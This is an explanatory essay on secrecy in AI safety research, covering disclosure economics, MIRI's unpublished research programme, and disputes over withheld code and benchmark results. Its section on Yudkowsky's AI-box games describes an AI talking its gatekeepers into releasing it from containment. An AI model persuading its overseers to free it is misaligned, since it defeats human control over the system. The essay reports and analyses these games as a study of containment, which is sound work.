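# Secrecy in AI safety research: what it costs, and when unpublished work can be believed

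## How outsiders judge research they cannot read

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Universities, non-profit institutes, government bodies and companies do this work and publish much of it, but they keep some of it private. A frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models of its time) may test whether its newest model could help a novice make a biological weapon, then publish its conclusion without the test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, went further in 2018 and made secrecy the default for its new results.

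*Nondisclosure* means keeping a result, method or dataset from everyone outside the group that produced it. *Selective disclosure* means publishing some results or conclusions while holding back others, or holding back the evidence behind them. The usual justification for either is an *information hazard*, which is true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it. A weapon recipe that doesn't work is not much of a hazard, so a group that calls its method too dangerous to publish is also claiming, without showing it, that the method works.

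Some outsiders can't suspend judgement on such claims, because they have decisions to make. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report also notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A government would want to read those tests, but posting them online in full would be unwise.

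### What publication does for a result

Suppose a team finds that a new training method halves the rate at which a model lies to its users, and publishes the paper, the code and the test questions. A critic reads the paper and notices that a third of the test questions also appear in the training data. A second team repeats the experiment on a different model and finds that the rate falls by a tenth. The first team issues a correction, which appears beside the paper for anyone who looks it up later. Other engineers build the method into their own systems, and some find that it doesn't work.

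Researchers may catch more errors by using each other's results than by deliberately replicating them, although scientists like to talk about criticism, replication and correction. Few researchers want to spend a year repeating someone else's experiment, but many want to build on it. Work that relies on a false result tends to go wrong, even if nobody set out to test that result.

A secretive group can do some of this checking internally by asking colleagues to attack the result and paying a second team to rerun it. But the colleagues are few, often share the assumptions that produced the mistake, and may have a stake in the answer. Publication lets outsiders with awkward questions examine the work themselves, though it doesn't guarantee reliability, because most papers get little scrutiny and researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished.

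Selective disclosure removes some of these benefits, depending on what is withheld. If the team above publishes its method but keeps its data private, others can rerun the experiment but can't find the overlap between training and test questions. If it publishes only the sentence "our method halves lying", others have only that claim to criticise.

A group may withhold a result because it fears that people will misuse it or that rivals will copy it. It may also have security reasons, since a detailed account of a safeguard helps people break it. Lawyers may object because of contracts, privacy rules or a pending lawsuit. Or the result may be embarrassing because it is weak, wrong or unflattering to the product. Groups seldom give embarrassment as their reason because, unlike the other four motives, it is not respectable.

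An outsider usually cannot tell these motives apart, because the group withholds the evidence that would distinguish them. Several motives can also apply at once. Suppose a company finds a simple trick that gets its model past all its safeguards. Publishing the trick would help misusers, please competitors, interest the company's opponents in court and make its engineers look careless. The company can truthfully cite the risk of misuse, and perhaps even its own staff could not say how much the other three concerns influenced the decision.

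### What an unseen claim is worth

That leaves the reader with only the claim and a guess about what sort of group makes it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the reader can conclude from these. The figures below are invented.

Take 1,000 groups working on a hard safety problem, of which one in five has made a real advance. Among the 200 with an advance, 90% announce it without showing it, which makes 180 true claims. Among the 800 without one, 45% announce an advance anyway, out of wishful thinking, honest error or salesmanship, which makes 360 false claims. So a reader who hears an unseen claim should believe it with probability

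$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.45} = \frac{180}{540} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The claim is still some evidence of an advance, since it raises the probability from 20% to 33%. But it is twice as likely to be false as true, even though nine in ten groups with an advance announce it and more than half of those without one don't claim to have one.

Suppose a reviewer reads the hidden work and approves 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. She approves 162 of the 180 true claims and 36 of the 360 false ones, so about 82% of the 198 claims she approves are true. A claim that was probably false before her review is now one that a reasonable person might act on, even though nobody else has read the research.

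This result depends on those two pass rates, though. If the group chooses which files the reviewer sees, and she passes half of the false claims instead of a tenth, her approval raises the probability only to 47%. Groups can also disclose the reviews themselves selectively. If each group can consult up to three reviewers with the original pass rates, whose mistakes are independent, and publicises the first favourable verdict while hiding the others, a false claim has a 27% chance of being approved. The approval that readers see then raises the probability that the claim is true to about 65%.

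The share of claims that are true could also reach 82% without a reviewer if only 5% of the groups without an advance, instead of 45%, were willing to announce one. There would then be 40 false claims and 180 true ones, out of 220. A community in which people very rarely make empty claims can do without a lot of checking. But people avoid empty claims partly because they expect to get caught, and a group that never publishes its evidence has much less reason to expect that. Secrecy therefore weakens this restraint as well as preventing outside checks.

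### Silence as bad news

So far we have assumed that the groups' behaviour is fixed in advance. In reality, a group decides what to show based partly on how it expects readers to react, and readers know this. In 1981, two economists worked out the consequences for sellers and buyers.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may label the box exactly, vaguely ("at least three apples") or not at all. He may not lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold him to a guarantee. If buyers assumed that an unlabelled box held 50 apples, the average, every seller with more than 50 would gain by labelling his box. The unlabelled boxes would then hold 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 would label theirs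 too, which would lower the average to 12.5, and so on down to zero. Economists call this process *unravelling*. Grossman's buyers anticipate it, so they read "at least six" as exactly six and assume that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller knows this and therefore discloses the exact number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but cannot falsify them. The core of the proof is short. Write $\theta$ for the product's quality, $x$ for the salesman's data and $r(x)$ for the report he chooses to make. He could always reveal everything, so he picks a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer's estimate at least as high:

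$$E[\theta \mid x] \le E[\theta \mid r(x)] \quad \text{for every } x.$$

When averaged over all the data the salesman might have held, both sides of the inequality equal the overall average quality, because a rational buyer is not wrong on average. Since one side never exceeds the other and their averages are equal, the two must be equal in every case, except possibly in cases with zero probability. So no salesman gains anything by hiding data, and the buyer ends up knowing all that matters. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism."

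This argument holds only under certain conditions, which both economists acknowledged and which research often fails to meet. When research does meet them, the argument implies that readers should treat every secret result as worthless and that every group with anything to show should publish at once.

One assumption is that checking a claim takes no effort. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. The patient can't verify this, because the doctor can't explain what he has contributed to the study of ulcers without putting the patient through years of medical school. Much safety research is hard for outsiders to check for the same reason, even when it is public.

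Disclosure must also be free of other costs, including the cost of helping rivals. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* calls information "proprietary" if releasing it reduces the present value of a firm's future cash flows. Smith's Stanford teaching slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the standard result for a fixed cost of disclosure $c$. Firms stay silent below a quality threshold $T$, where $T - c$ equals the average quality of the firms below $T$. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that average is $T/2$, so $T = 2c$. A cost of 10 points therefore keeps every firm below 20 silent, and readers value a silent firm at 10. Silence is still bad news, but readers no longer take it to mean a quality of zero. Smith adds that the cost depends on what competitors can do with the information. An AI company loses little by publishing a safety score, which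 rivals cannot use, but may lose a good deal by publishing the technique that produced it.

In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify both the product data and the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know," so she can tell when he is hiding something. This condition, which Milgrom flags near the end of his model, is the most important one for secret research because readers mostly can't tell when a group is hiding something. They don't know how many experiments a group ran, or whether a quiet group is withholding a result or has none.

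### Groups that really cannot publish

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt their firms' earnings. In the best-known model from that paper, as Smith presents it, some managers have no information and cannot prove it. The market cannot distinguish them from managers who are withholding bad news, so managers with bad news can hide among them. As Ostaszewski and Gietzmann summarise in *Value creation with dyes disclosure option*, managers therefore disclose only values above a cutoff. Smith points out that the mathematics is the same if a manager has information but cannot credibly convey it. This version fits information hazards, because some groups have good work that they must not show and cannot prove that this is why they withhold it.

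Let quality run evenly from 0 to 100 again, and let a real hazard bar a quarter of all groups from publishing, regardless of how good their work is. The others are free to publish or not. At the threshold $T$ a free group is indifferent between showing its work and passing for a silent one. With $p$ for the share of barred groups, Smith's condition becomes

$$p\,(50 - T) = (1-p)\,\frac{T^2}{200},$$

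and $p = 1/4$ gives $T = 33\tfrac{1}{3}$. It is easy to check by counting. Out of 1,200 groups, 300 are barred, and their work averages 50. Of the 900 free groups, the 300 whose work falls below 33 stay silent, and theirs averages about 17. So 600 groups are silent, their average is 33, and that is what a rational reader takes silence to be worth. Half of them have no hazard to protect.

The reader's estimates are right on average but can be far off for individual groups. A group barred from publishing, with work worth 90, gets credit for 33, and so does a group that is free to publish but has work worth only 5. Because the reader can't tell the two apart, weak groups get some of the credit that careful groups deserve.

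Changing the share of barred groups gives a less obvious result:

| Groups barred by a real hazard | Free groups stay silent below | Silent groups that have a real hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10% |
| 10% | 24 | 32% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% |
| 50% | 41 | 71% |

If quality is evenly spread, the last column is the square root of the first. When real hazards are rare, most groups that claim a hazard don't have one. If hazards bar one group in a hundred from publishing, nine in ten silent groups are hiding weak work. So a reader who is told that work is too dangerous to publish needs to know roughly how often research in that field really is too dangerous, and for much of AI safety nobody has a good estimate.

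The assumption that barred groups are merely average is also doubtful for AI, where the most powerful results may well be the most dangerous. If the barred quarter averages 75 instead of 50 and the free groups stay the same, the value of silence rises from 33 to about 45. This gives more free groups a reason to keep quiet, since silence now benefits those with results up to about 45. The share of silent groups with a real hazard therefore falls from 50% to about 43%.

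At least in the model, the solution is to let someone check the hazard even if nobody can publish the result. If a trusted outsider could certify which groups are barred from publishing, outsiders would judge those groups by their true average. Groups that are free to publish could no longer pass as barred, and unravelling would start again.

### Whether people are sceptical enough

All of this assumes that readers reason about silence as carefully as an economist does. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that assumption with a simple laboratory game. A sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what she had or had not seen. They also asked senders how they thought receivers would act, and receivers what they thought senders were withholding.

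The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, although the theory of Grossman and Milgrom predicts that they would disclose nearly everything. How much they withheld varied with their beliefs about the receivers, and those beliefs were accurate on average. Withholding bad news benefited the senders because many receivers made the mistake of not being sceptical enough when information was withheld.

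Jin and her co-authors found that receivers were not sceptical enough when they lacked repeated feedback. Professional readers with a lot at stake, such as government officials assessing a company's safety claims, may well do better than the people in this laboratory game, but their feedback looks worse. Someone who buys a box of apples finds out the same day how many it held, whereas someone who gives a secret research programme the benefit of the doubt may wait decades to learn what was in its files, or may never learn.

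In the example with barred groups, suppose readers ignore the strategic reasons for silence and value silent groups at the plain average of 50. Every free group below 50 then stays quiet. The silent groups are worth 35 on average, so readers overrate them by 15 points, and only 40% of them have a real hazard. More groups stay silent than would if readers took the strategy into account.

Partial silence seems even harder to interpret. In the second model in *Good News and Bad News*, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, and he shows her the most favourable items. If a group runs ten tests, with independent scores distributed evenly between 0 and 100, and reports only the best two, those scores will on average be about 91 and 82. A reader who knows there were ten tests can correct for this, but one who doesn't will think the system is excellent.

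In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which a sender picks verifiable evidence from a larger pool to influence a receiver. They designed it to separate the effect of selection (showing the best of what one has) from that of concealment (showing less). The results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions and pointed to selection rather than concealment. This suggests that the length of a system card, the report a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards, is a poor guide to its candour.

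Another laboratory study, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, let senders disclose up to two attributes instead of one. Senders then revealed more unfavourable information, because they expected that showing one attribute and hiding the other would look suspicious. But receivers did not become more suspicious. They failed to connect what the sender had shown them with what she had left out.

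## A research institute that stopped publishing: MIRI from 2018

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It later published a good deal of mathematics on the subject, including logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements.

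In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would mostly stop publishing. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default." Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

The policy covered a programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, described it only in outline. The researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train nearly all modern AI, that would produce systems people could understand from the start. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares was optimistic and said that "none of us expect this research to die soon."

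### The reasons for secrecy

Soares worried that alignment research might accidentally improve capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. He thought MIRI's ideas might turn out to be like interval arithmetic or like probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and Soares thought alignment insights of that kind should be shared with everyone. Probability theory can't sort cat pictures by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that do. Since nobody could tell in advance which kind MIRI's ideas would be, he wanted to delay publication, possibly for a very long time.

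He added that this worry mattered less if human-level AI was close, because MIRI's ideas would then come too late to influence capabilities much. But his colleagues disagreed about how much time was left, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if that time was short.

Another reason was that researchers who expected to publish avoided ideas that might be dangerous, which could include most of the deep ideas they were looking for. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. This is plausible, but the evidence is a few people's impressions of their own productivity.

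Soares also thought that outsiders weren't missing much. He compared MIRI's unfinished work, at best, to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations, he argued, and explaining unfinished work to strangers would slow down a team in a hurry. But Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday, so the analogy also supports publishing unfinished work.

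These reasons conflict somewhat. If unfinished ideas are no use to other researchers, they can't be much use to people building more powerful AI. Both reasons can hold if the ideas are useless to almost everyone but valuable to a few very able readers, though those readers are also the most likely to notice flaws in the ideas.

Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, to get feedback from other scientists and to show donors that its work was worth supporting. MIRI would also do less to speed up other people's research, though this didn't worry him much. He still expected MIRI's own research to go faster overall. He said he was describing how he thought about the decision, not trying to give an argument that would convince any rational person in his position.

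### How the secret research went

A year later, MIRI reported "steady progress" but said the concrete results were disappointing. In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* announced that the project had "largely failed." Soares said neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work. The statement gave no technical details of what they had tried or where they got stuck.

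MIRI deserves some credit for announcing this failure, which no outsider could have discovered. Economic models of disclosure predict that a group with bad news will keep quiet if it can. The announcement makes it more likely that MIRI's leaders were also sincere in 2018. But a donor who fully trusted their honesty then would still have overestimated the research, because the leaders overestimated it themselves.

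MIRI spent the next two years looking for more promising plans, and in 2023 it began to put policy and public communication ahead of research. Bourgon, by then its chief executive, explained that MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Politicians and the public had also taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, some of which it still supported, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster."

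### Paying for research that nobody could read

MIRI raised $946,981 from 345 donors in its first fundraiser after announcing the policy (MIRI 2018). This was well above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million. Many donors were still willing to give, although they knew much less about the work they were funding.

Many small donors relied on a pseudonymous reviewer called Larks. In *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks set out to do for AI safety roughly what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health, by reading what each organisation had produced during the year and comparing it with the budget. This was difficult with MIRI, which had stopped publishing most of its research while its spending rose from $3.75 million in 2018 to $6 million in 2019.

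In a 2019 review, Larks accepted that secrecy might be necessary and that donors should not push researchers to publish dangerous work to get funding. But Larks also listed less flattering explanations for MIRI's silence. MIRI might have failed to produce anything publishable, or its researchers might enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets. Larks didn't think the researchers' obvious intelligence ruled these out, because talented teams have spent years in isolation on pointless work. Larks also gave little weight to MIRI's admission of slow progress, reasoning that such reports mostly reflect how much an organisation likes to promote itself.

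Larks printed the final decision in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first. In the coded text, Larks wrote that they had donated to MIRI for many years and admired its work, but could not "in good faith" give that year because of the lack of disclosure. MIRI's already large budget was another reason.

One researcher whom MIRI funded replied that donors could judge an organisation by its public output alone. Donors who did this would value hidden work at zero, as the buyers in Grossman's model do with an unlabelled box. The rule would have worked quite well for MIRI, given how the secret programme ended, but donors following it would also have valued a secret breakthrough at zero.

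MIRI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, made a different choice. The foundation, which gives heavily to AI safety, contributed $4.38 million in 2020, about two-thirds of the support that MIRI listed for that year. A foundation of that size can ask for private explanations that small donors would never get. Small donors who saw the grant learned only that a larger donor had decided to give, which is not much help without the reasons.

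Larks continued the series with *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. By the 2021 edition, Larks had acquired many conflicts of interest and could not disclose all of them individually because of another ethical obligation. Readers who had turned to Larks because they couldn't check MIRI themselves now also had to rely partly on trust in judging Larks's independence.

### Whether anyone had checked before

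Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, the web forum where much of this argument took place, doubted that secrecy had deprived MIRI of much outside checking. He told a critic that most of academia and industry had no interest in MIRI's work even when it published freely. A few people on LessWrong did engage, but two of them mainly responded that they didn't see why the approach would work. Pace thought MIRI could hardly get a more negative response unless someone proved that the approach failed, which he considered unlikely.

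He was right that few people were checking. Pace remembered MIRI preparing many formal papers for a conference in Puerto Rico, in case a field suddenly formed around them. Almost nobody read the papers or built on them.

But a few outsiders did examine MIRI's published work, and some of their conclusions affected its funding. Open Philanthropy reviewed the research in 2016, made many criticisms and gave MIRI $500,000, less than it could have given. Daniel Dewey, who led the foundation's grants for technical AI research, later estimated a roughly 10% chance that MIRI's main line of theory would be very helpful. However, Pace and another commenter recalled that the logical induction paper had persuaded Open Philanthropy to make a substantial donation.

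Academic philosophers also examined functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how a rational agent should choose. Larks thought their criticisms were mostly mistaken, but that the philosophers had convincingly shown that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work they criticised. Larks saw this as a sign of isolation, which had probably worsened since MIRI stopped publishing.

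So Pace's argument shows that secrecy deprived MIRI of only a few critics, but those critics had influenced large grants and found a real weakness. They needed published work to read, which is partly why Pace wanted MIRI to keep writing up a few clear results.

It is less clear that publication would have ended the 2017 programme any sooner. MIRI's leaders had often heard that other people didn't see the point of their work, and had carried on anyway. A reader might have found a fatal flaw in the published work, but hearing from more people who didn't see the point would probably have made no difference.

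### Secrecy between colleagues

Few outsiders could check the work, so more depended on the people inside. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes how this went before the public policy existed. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a closely connected organisation that ran reasoning workshops.) She writes that many of her colleagues worked on secret projects she learned almost nothing about.

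Taylor and other researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that they had a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. That makes one busy person responsible for noticing that two researchers are making the same mistake, or that one has already solved the other's problem. Taylor also says people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, on the grounds that open discussion could make it arrive sooner.

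Commenters disagreed about how strange this was. One pointed out that such rules are ordinary in classified government work, where people can't discuss certain projects even within their own small group. Taylor answered that the rule concealed only who had a secret project, from which a spy would learn almost nothing about AI. MIRI could have let people say "I'm working on something secret" without saying more. She concluded that the rule must have had some other purpose, such as controlling people by isolating them. Her criticism of the rule seems right, but her conclusion about motive is much weaker, since nervous organisations often make rules stricter than necessary.

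Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them but had misconstrued some conversations. His example from her post was about a possible plan for using advanced AI, not about the rule against asking questions.

Much of the argument was about the mental health crises Taylor had also described, including her own. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disputed her account of what caused them. In her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor noted that her original post had fallen from over 200 points in readers' votes to 61, while Alexander's comment had reached 382. Because the votes covered the whole dispute, they are little help in judging what she wrote about secrecy.

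Taylor left too early to describe how the 2018 policy worked. The policy may even have made MIRI more open internally. One of its purposes was to let researchers share an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers later, before any wider release, which suggests that they had been holding ideas back from each other. But *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* later argued that a central organisation that was "open on the inside, closed to the outside" could reconcile secrecy with collaboration, and that MIRI had not lived up to its potential to do this.

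### The AI-box games

Many years earlier, Yudkowsky had asked people to believe a result without seeing the evidence. In 2002 he was arguing with people who thought a dangerous AI would be safe in a sealed computer if it could only exchange text with its programmers. He thought a machine smarter than any human would persuade its programmers to release it. His opponents said that nothing it wrote could persuade them.

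Yudkowsky proposed to settle this with a game. He would play the AI, an opponent would play the gatekeeper, and they would talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. He played Nathan Russell in March, offering $10 if Russell kept him in, and David McFadzean in July, offering $20. Both let him out. *AI-Box Experiment*, a later summary, reports that the AI player won three of five games in all.

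The players published the outcomes but not the conversations. Yudkowsky's written rules, which he drew up after the second game, forbid either player to reveal anything else unless both agree. He wanted to keep the players from worrying about embarrassment, and to stop sceptics from reading the winning argument and announcing that it wouldn't have worked on them.

This makes some sense, because he was attacking the claim that no gatekeeper would ever give in, and one gatekeeper who does is enough to refute it, however that gatekeeper was persuaded. The loser also confirms the result, so Yudkowsky could not have invented a victory unless his opponent was willing to lie about having lost. Other people have since played the game, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a first-hand account by one who gave in.

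But nobody can learn from the outcomes alone how often this would happen or why it did. Yudkowsky played only five games, and he chose opponents who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. The written rules also require the gatekeeper to keep talking, so an AI player might win by wearing someone down, whereas a real guard could walk away. A gatekeeper might also let the AI out to make the public take the danger more seriously. A transcript would help readers choose between these explanations and might help someone train better gatekeepers.

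Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence." One reader, Hal Finney, suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game, to show how firmly he meant to resist. This would have made the result more convincing without revealing anything about the winning argument.

A report of this kind is easiest to believe when the outcome is simple and someone who wanted the opposite result confirms it. MIRI's secret research had neither advantage, because whether a new theory of optimisation is promising is a matter of judgement, and its inventors made that judgement in 2018.

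### A failure without details

In 2020, outsiders learned that a capable team at MIRI had spent nearly four years on an alternative to gradient descent and had lost hope in it. MIRI spent roughly $17 million on all its work from 2018 to 2020, and this programme was its largest focus. Outsiders would not have learned even this much in a field where groups drop failed projects without announcing it.

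But suppose a researcher in 2021 wanted to try something similar. Her best next step would depend on which of Soares's three possible explanations was right. If MIRI had a good idea and carried it out badly, she should try again. If the theory was flawed, she would need a different one, and if the problem was too hard, she should probably work on something else. To find out, she would need to know which designs MIRI had tried and how each failed.

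A researcher who tries MIRI's approach might spend years repeating its mistakes without ever finding out. In 2018, Soares listed duplicated effort among the drawbacks of releasing results late. There is no public example of anyone repeating MIRI's failure, and the approach was unusual enough that perhaps nobody has. Former staff can also warn people they know, though a researcher in Berkeley is more likely to hear from them than one in Bangalore.

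The original case for secrecy has also weakened. Bourgon reports that most of MIRI's researchers took part in a late 2023 poll on when AI would reach human level, and their median answer was nine years away. Soares had argued that MIRI's ideas were less likely to speed up AI if time was short, so by his reasoning it was now less dangerous to explain what went wrong. But writing up failed research takes time, and an institute that expects disaster may see little point in it.

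Even the basic history is hard to follow from outside. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee, speaking personally, said that "the research push of 2020/2021" was the right bet but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing." Those dates don't match the programme that MIRI began in 2017 and had largely given up on by December 2020. The employee may have misremembered the dates or meant another project that also failed.

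## Academic suspicion of AI results described but not shown

MIRI said so little about its secret results that academics had almost nothing to object to. AI companies more often announce a result, sometimes in the best-known scientific journals, but withhold the code, the data or the model behind it. Scientists have publicly protested this since at least 2020.

A scientist who reads a company's announcement of an AI result may doubt that the result is true. Or she may accept the result but doubt the company's account of how it was produced, such as how much human help the AI had. Evidence that settles one doubt often doesn't settle the other.

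### Google's breast-cancer system

In January 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google Health reported in *Nature* that their AI system could find breast cancer in mammograms better than radiologists could. The BBC, CBC and CNBC all ran the story, according to *Scientists voice concerns call for transparency and reproducibility in AI research*, a press release from UHN, the Toronto hospital network where the study's leading critic worked.

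That critic was Benjamin Haibe-Kains, who uses computers to study genetic data. In October 2020, he, Adam and colleagues argued in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* that the lack of detail about Google's methods and code undermined the study's scientific value. Haibe-Kains said the problem was a trend of several years, not "this study in particular." *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes this remark in its own complaint about AI papers that read like advertisements.

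The missing details matter because many small choices in training affect the resulting system. A modern AI model is a huge set of numbers that a program tunes on examples, and the result depends on choices such as how large each adjustment is, when the tuning stops and how the program crops or rotates the images beforehand. A second team that follows Google's written description can make these choices differently and end up with a different system. If that system misses more cancers, nobody can tell whether Google's result was wrong or the second team guessed a setting badly.

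The Google team replied in *Nature* that academics could apply for access to its largest source of scans, but that releasing medical data always carries some risk that someone will identify the patients. A model can also leak information about its training data. The team said much of the code was tied to Google's internal systems and would be of little use to anyone else. It also mentioned unsettled legal liability and the need for medical technology to cover its costs.

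Privacy is a good reason to withhold scans and a fair reason to withhold the trained model. It doesn't apply to the settings, which contain no patient information. The argument about internal systems is weaker than it looks, because researchers can learn a lot from code they can't run.

But a hospital could not have learned from the code alone whether the system would find cancers in its own patients, which was what it most wanted to know. To find out, someone outside Google would have to run the trained system on new scans, withhold the diagnoses and count the mistakes. Google could have kept all its code secret during such a test. Readers of the paper could neither rebuild the system nor try it out, so they could not check how Google had made it or how well it worked.

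### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold programs predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the team behind AlphaFold 2 shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules. DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2, but *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without its code.

In GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*, Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said researchers were emailing each other about DeepMind's claims within an hour. She described their reaction: "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them." Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, who reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature*, repeatedly asked for the code without getting it, according to a protest letter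 that he and nine others sent to the journal and that Retraction Watch reported on in *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024).

The letter called this much disclosure "appropriate for an announcement on a company website" but not for a scientific paper. Undark reported that more than 1,000 people had signed it by 28 May. The signatories complained that they had no proper way to look for errors in AlphaFold 3, an objection that did not depend on having found one.

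I think Dunbrack's experience is the most worrying part of this, because people who can't check a paper assume that the referees could.

 A referee who has only the manuscript can catch a contradiction or a missing comparison, but she can't catch a bug in the program.

DeepMind offered a web server instead of the code. Users entered a protein's sequence and got back a predicted structure. A biologist who had just worked out a structure but hadn't published it could test whether AlphaFold 3 predicted it correctly. But she could run only a few predictions a day, and she couldn't test a new drug candidate because the server accepted only a set list of small molecules.

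The journal and the company also gave different reasons for the missing code. According to *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a *Nature* news report reposted by Human Progress, DeepMind said that the server balanced access for researchers against its commercial interests. DeepMind's spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest that the reason was biosecurity, because someone could use the program to make something harmful. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* calls this concern understandable but notes that DeepMind had never explicitly given it as a reason. Both motives may have been real, but outsiders had only DeepMind's word for the commercial motive and Skipper's hint about biosecurity.

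Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind soon promised on X that academics would be able to download the model within six months. The commentator in Undark objected that the post was not binding. DeepMind kept the promise, and Goddard (2024) announced the release to a mailing list on 11 November in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use. Academics could also request the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, and approval took two or three days.

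A year later, Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* described OpenFold3, an open alternative to DeepMind's program. Rebuilding a system from its published description is slow and expensive, but it tests whether the description was good enough to follow.

### OpenAI's score on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, the best AI models could solve only about 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch ran its own test, in which the model solved about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) cites this discrepancy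 as a reason to examine AI benchmarks more closely.

Epoch did not accuse OpenAI of making up the number. *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes Epoch as suggesting that OpenAI might have used a more powerful *scaffold*, the software around a model that lets it run code and take several steps, or given the model more computing time. OpenAI might also have used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a newer set of 290.

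The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap, so some of it probably came from the model itself or the computing behind it. If the newer set kept all 180 older problems, a model that solved a quarter of them (45) and none of the new ones would still have scored about 16%.

There is good evidence for this. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version of o3, said that the public version was "a different model tuned for chat/product use" and that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had also given some warning in December, when he said that OpenAI got over 25% internally "in aggressive test-time compute settings," according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

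OpenAI's announcement was therefore probably true of the model it had in December. But someone who read about the 25% score and then used o3 in April was using a different model with the same name. Epoch could test only the public model, so OpenAI's word is still the only evidence for the original score.

The test itself was also less independent than it had seemed. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and the public learned this only on the day of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch had asked for permission before it introduced the benchmark in November, but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but Epoch admitted that many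 of them hadn't known.

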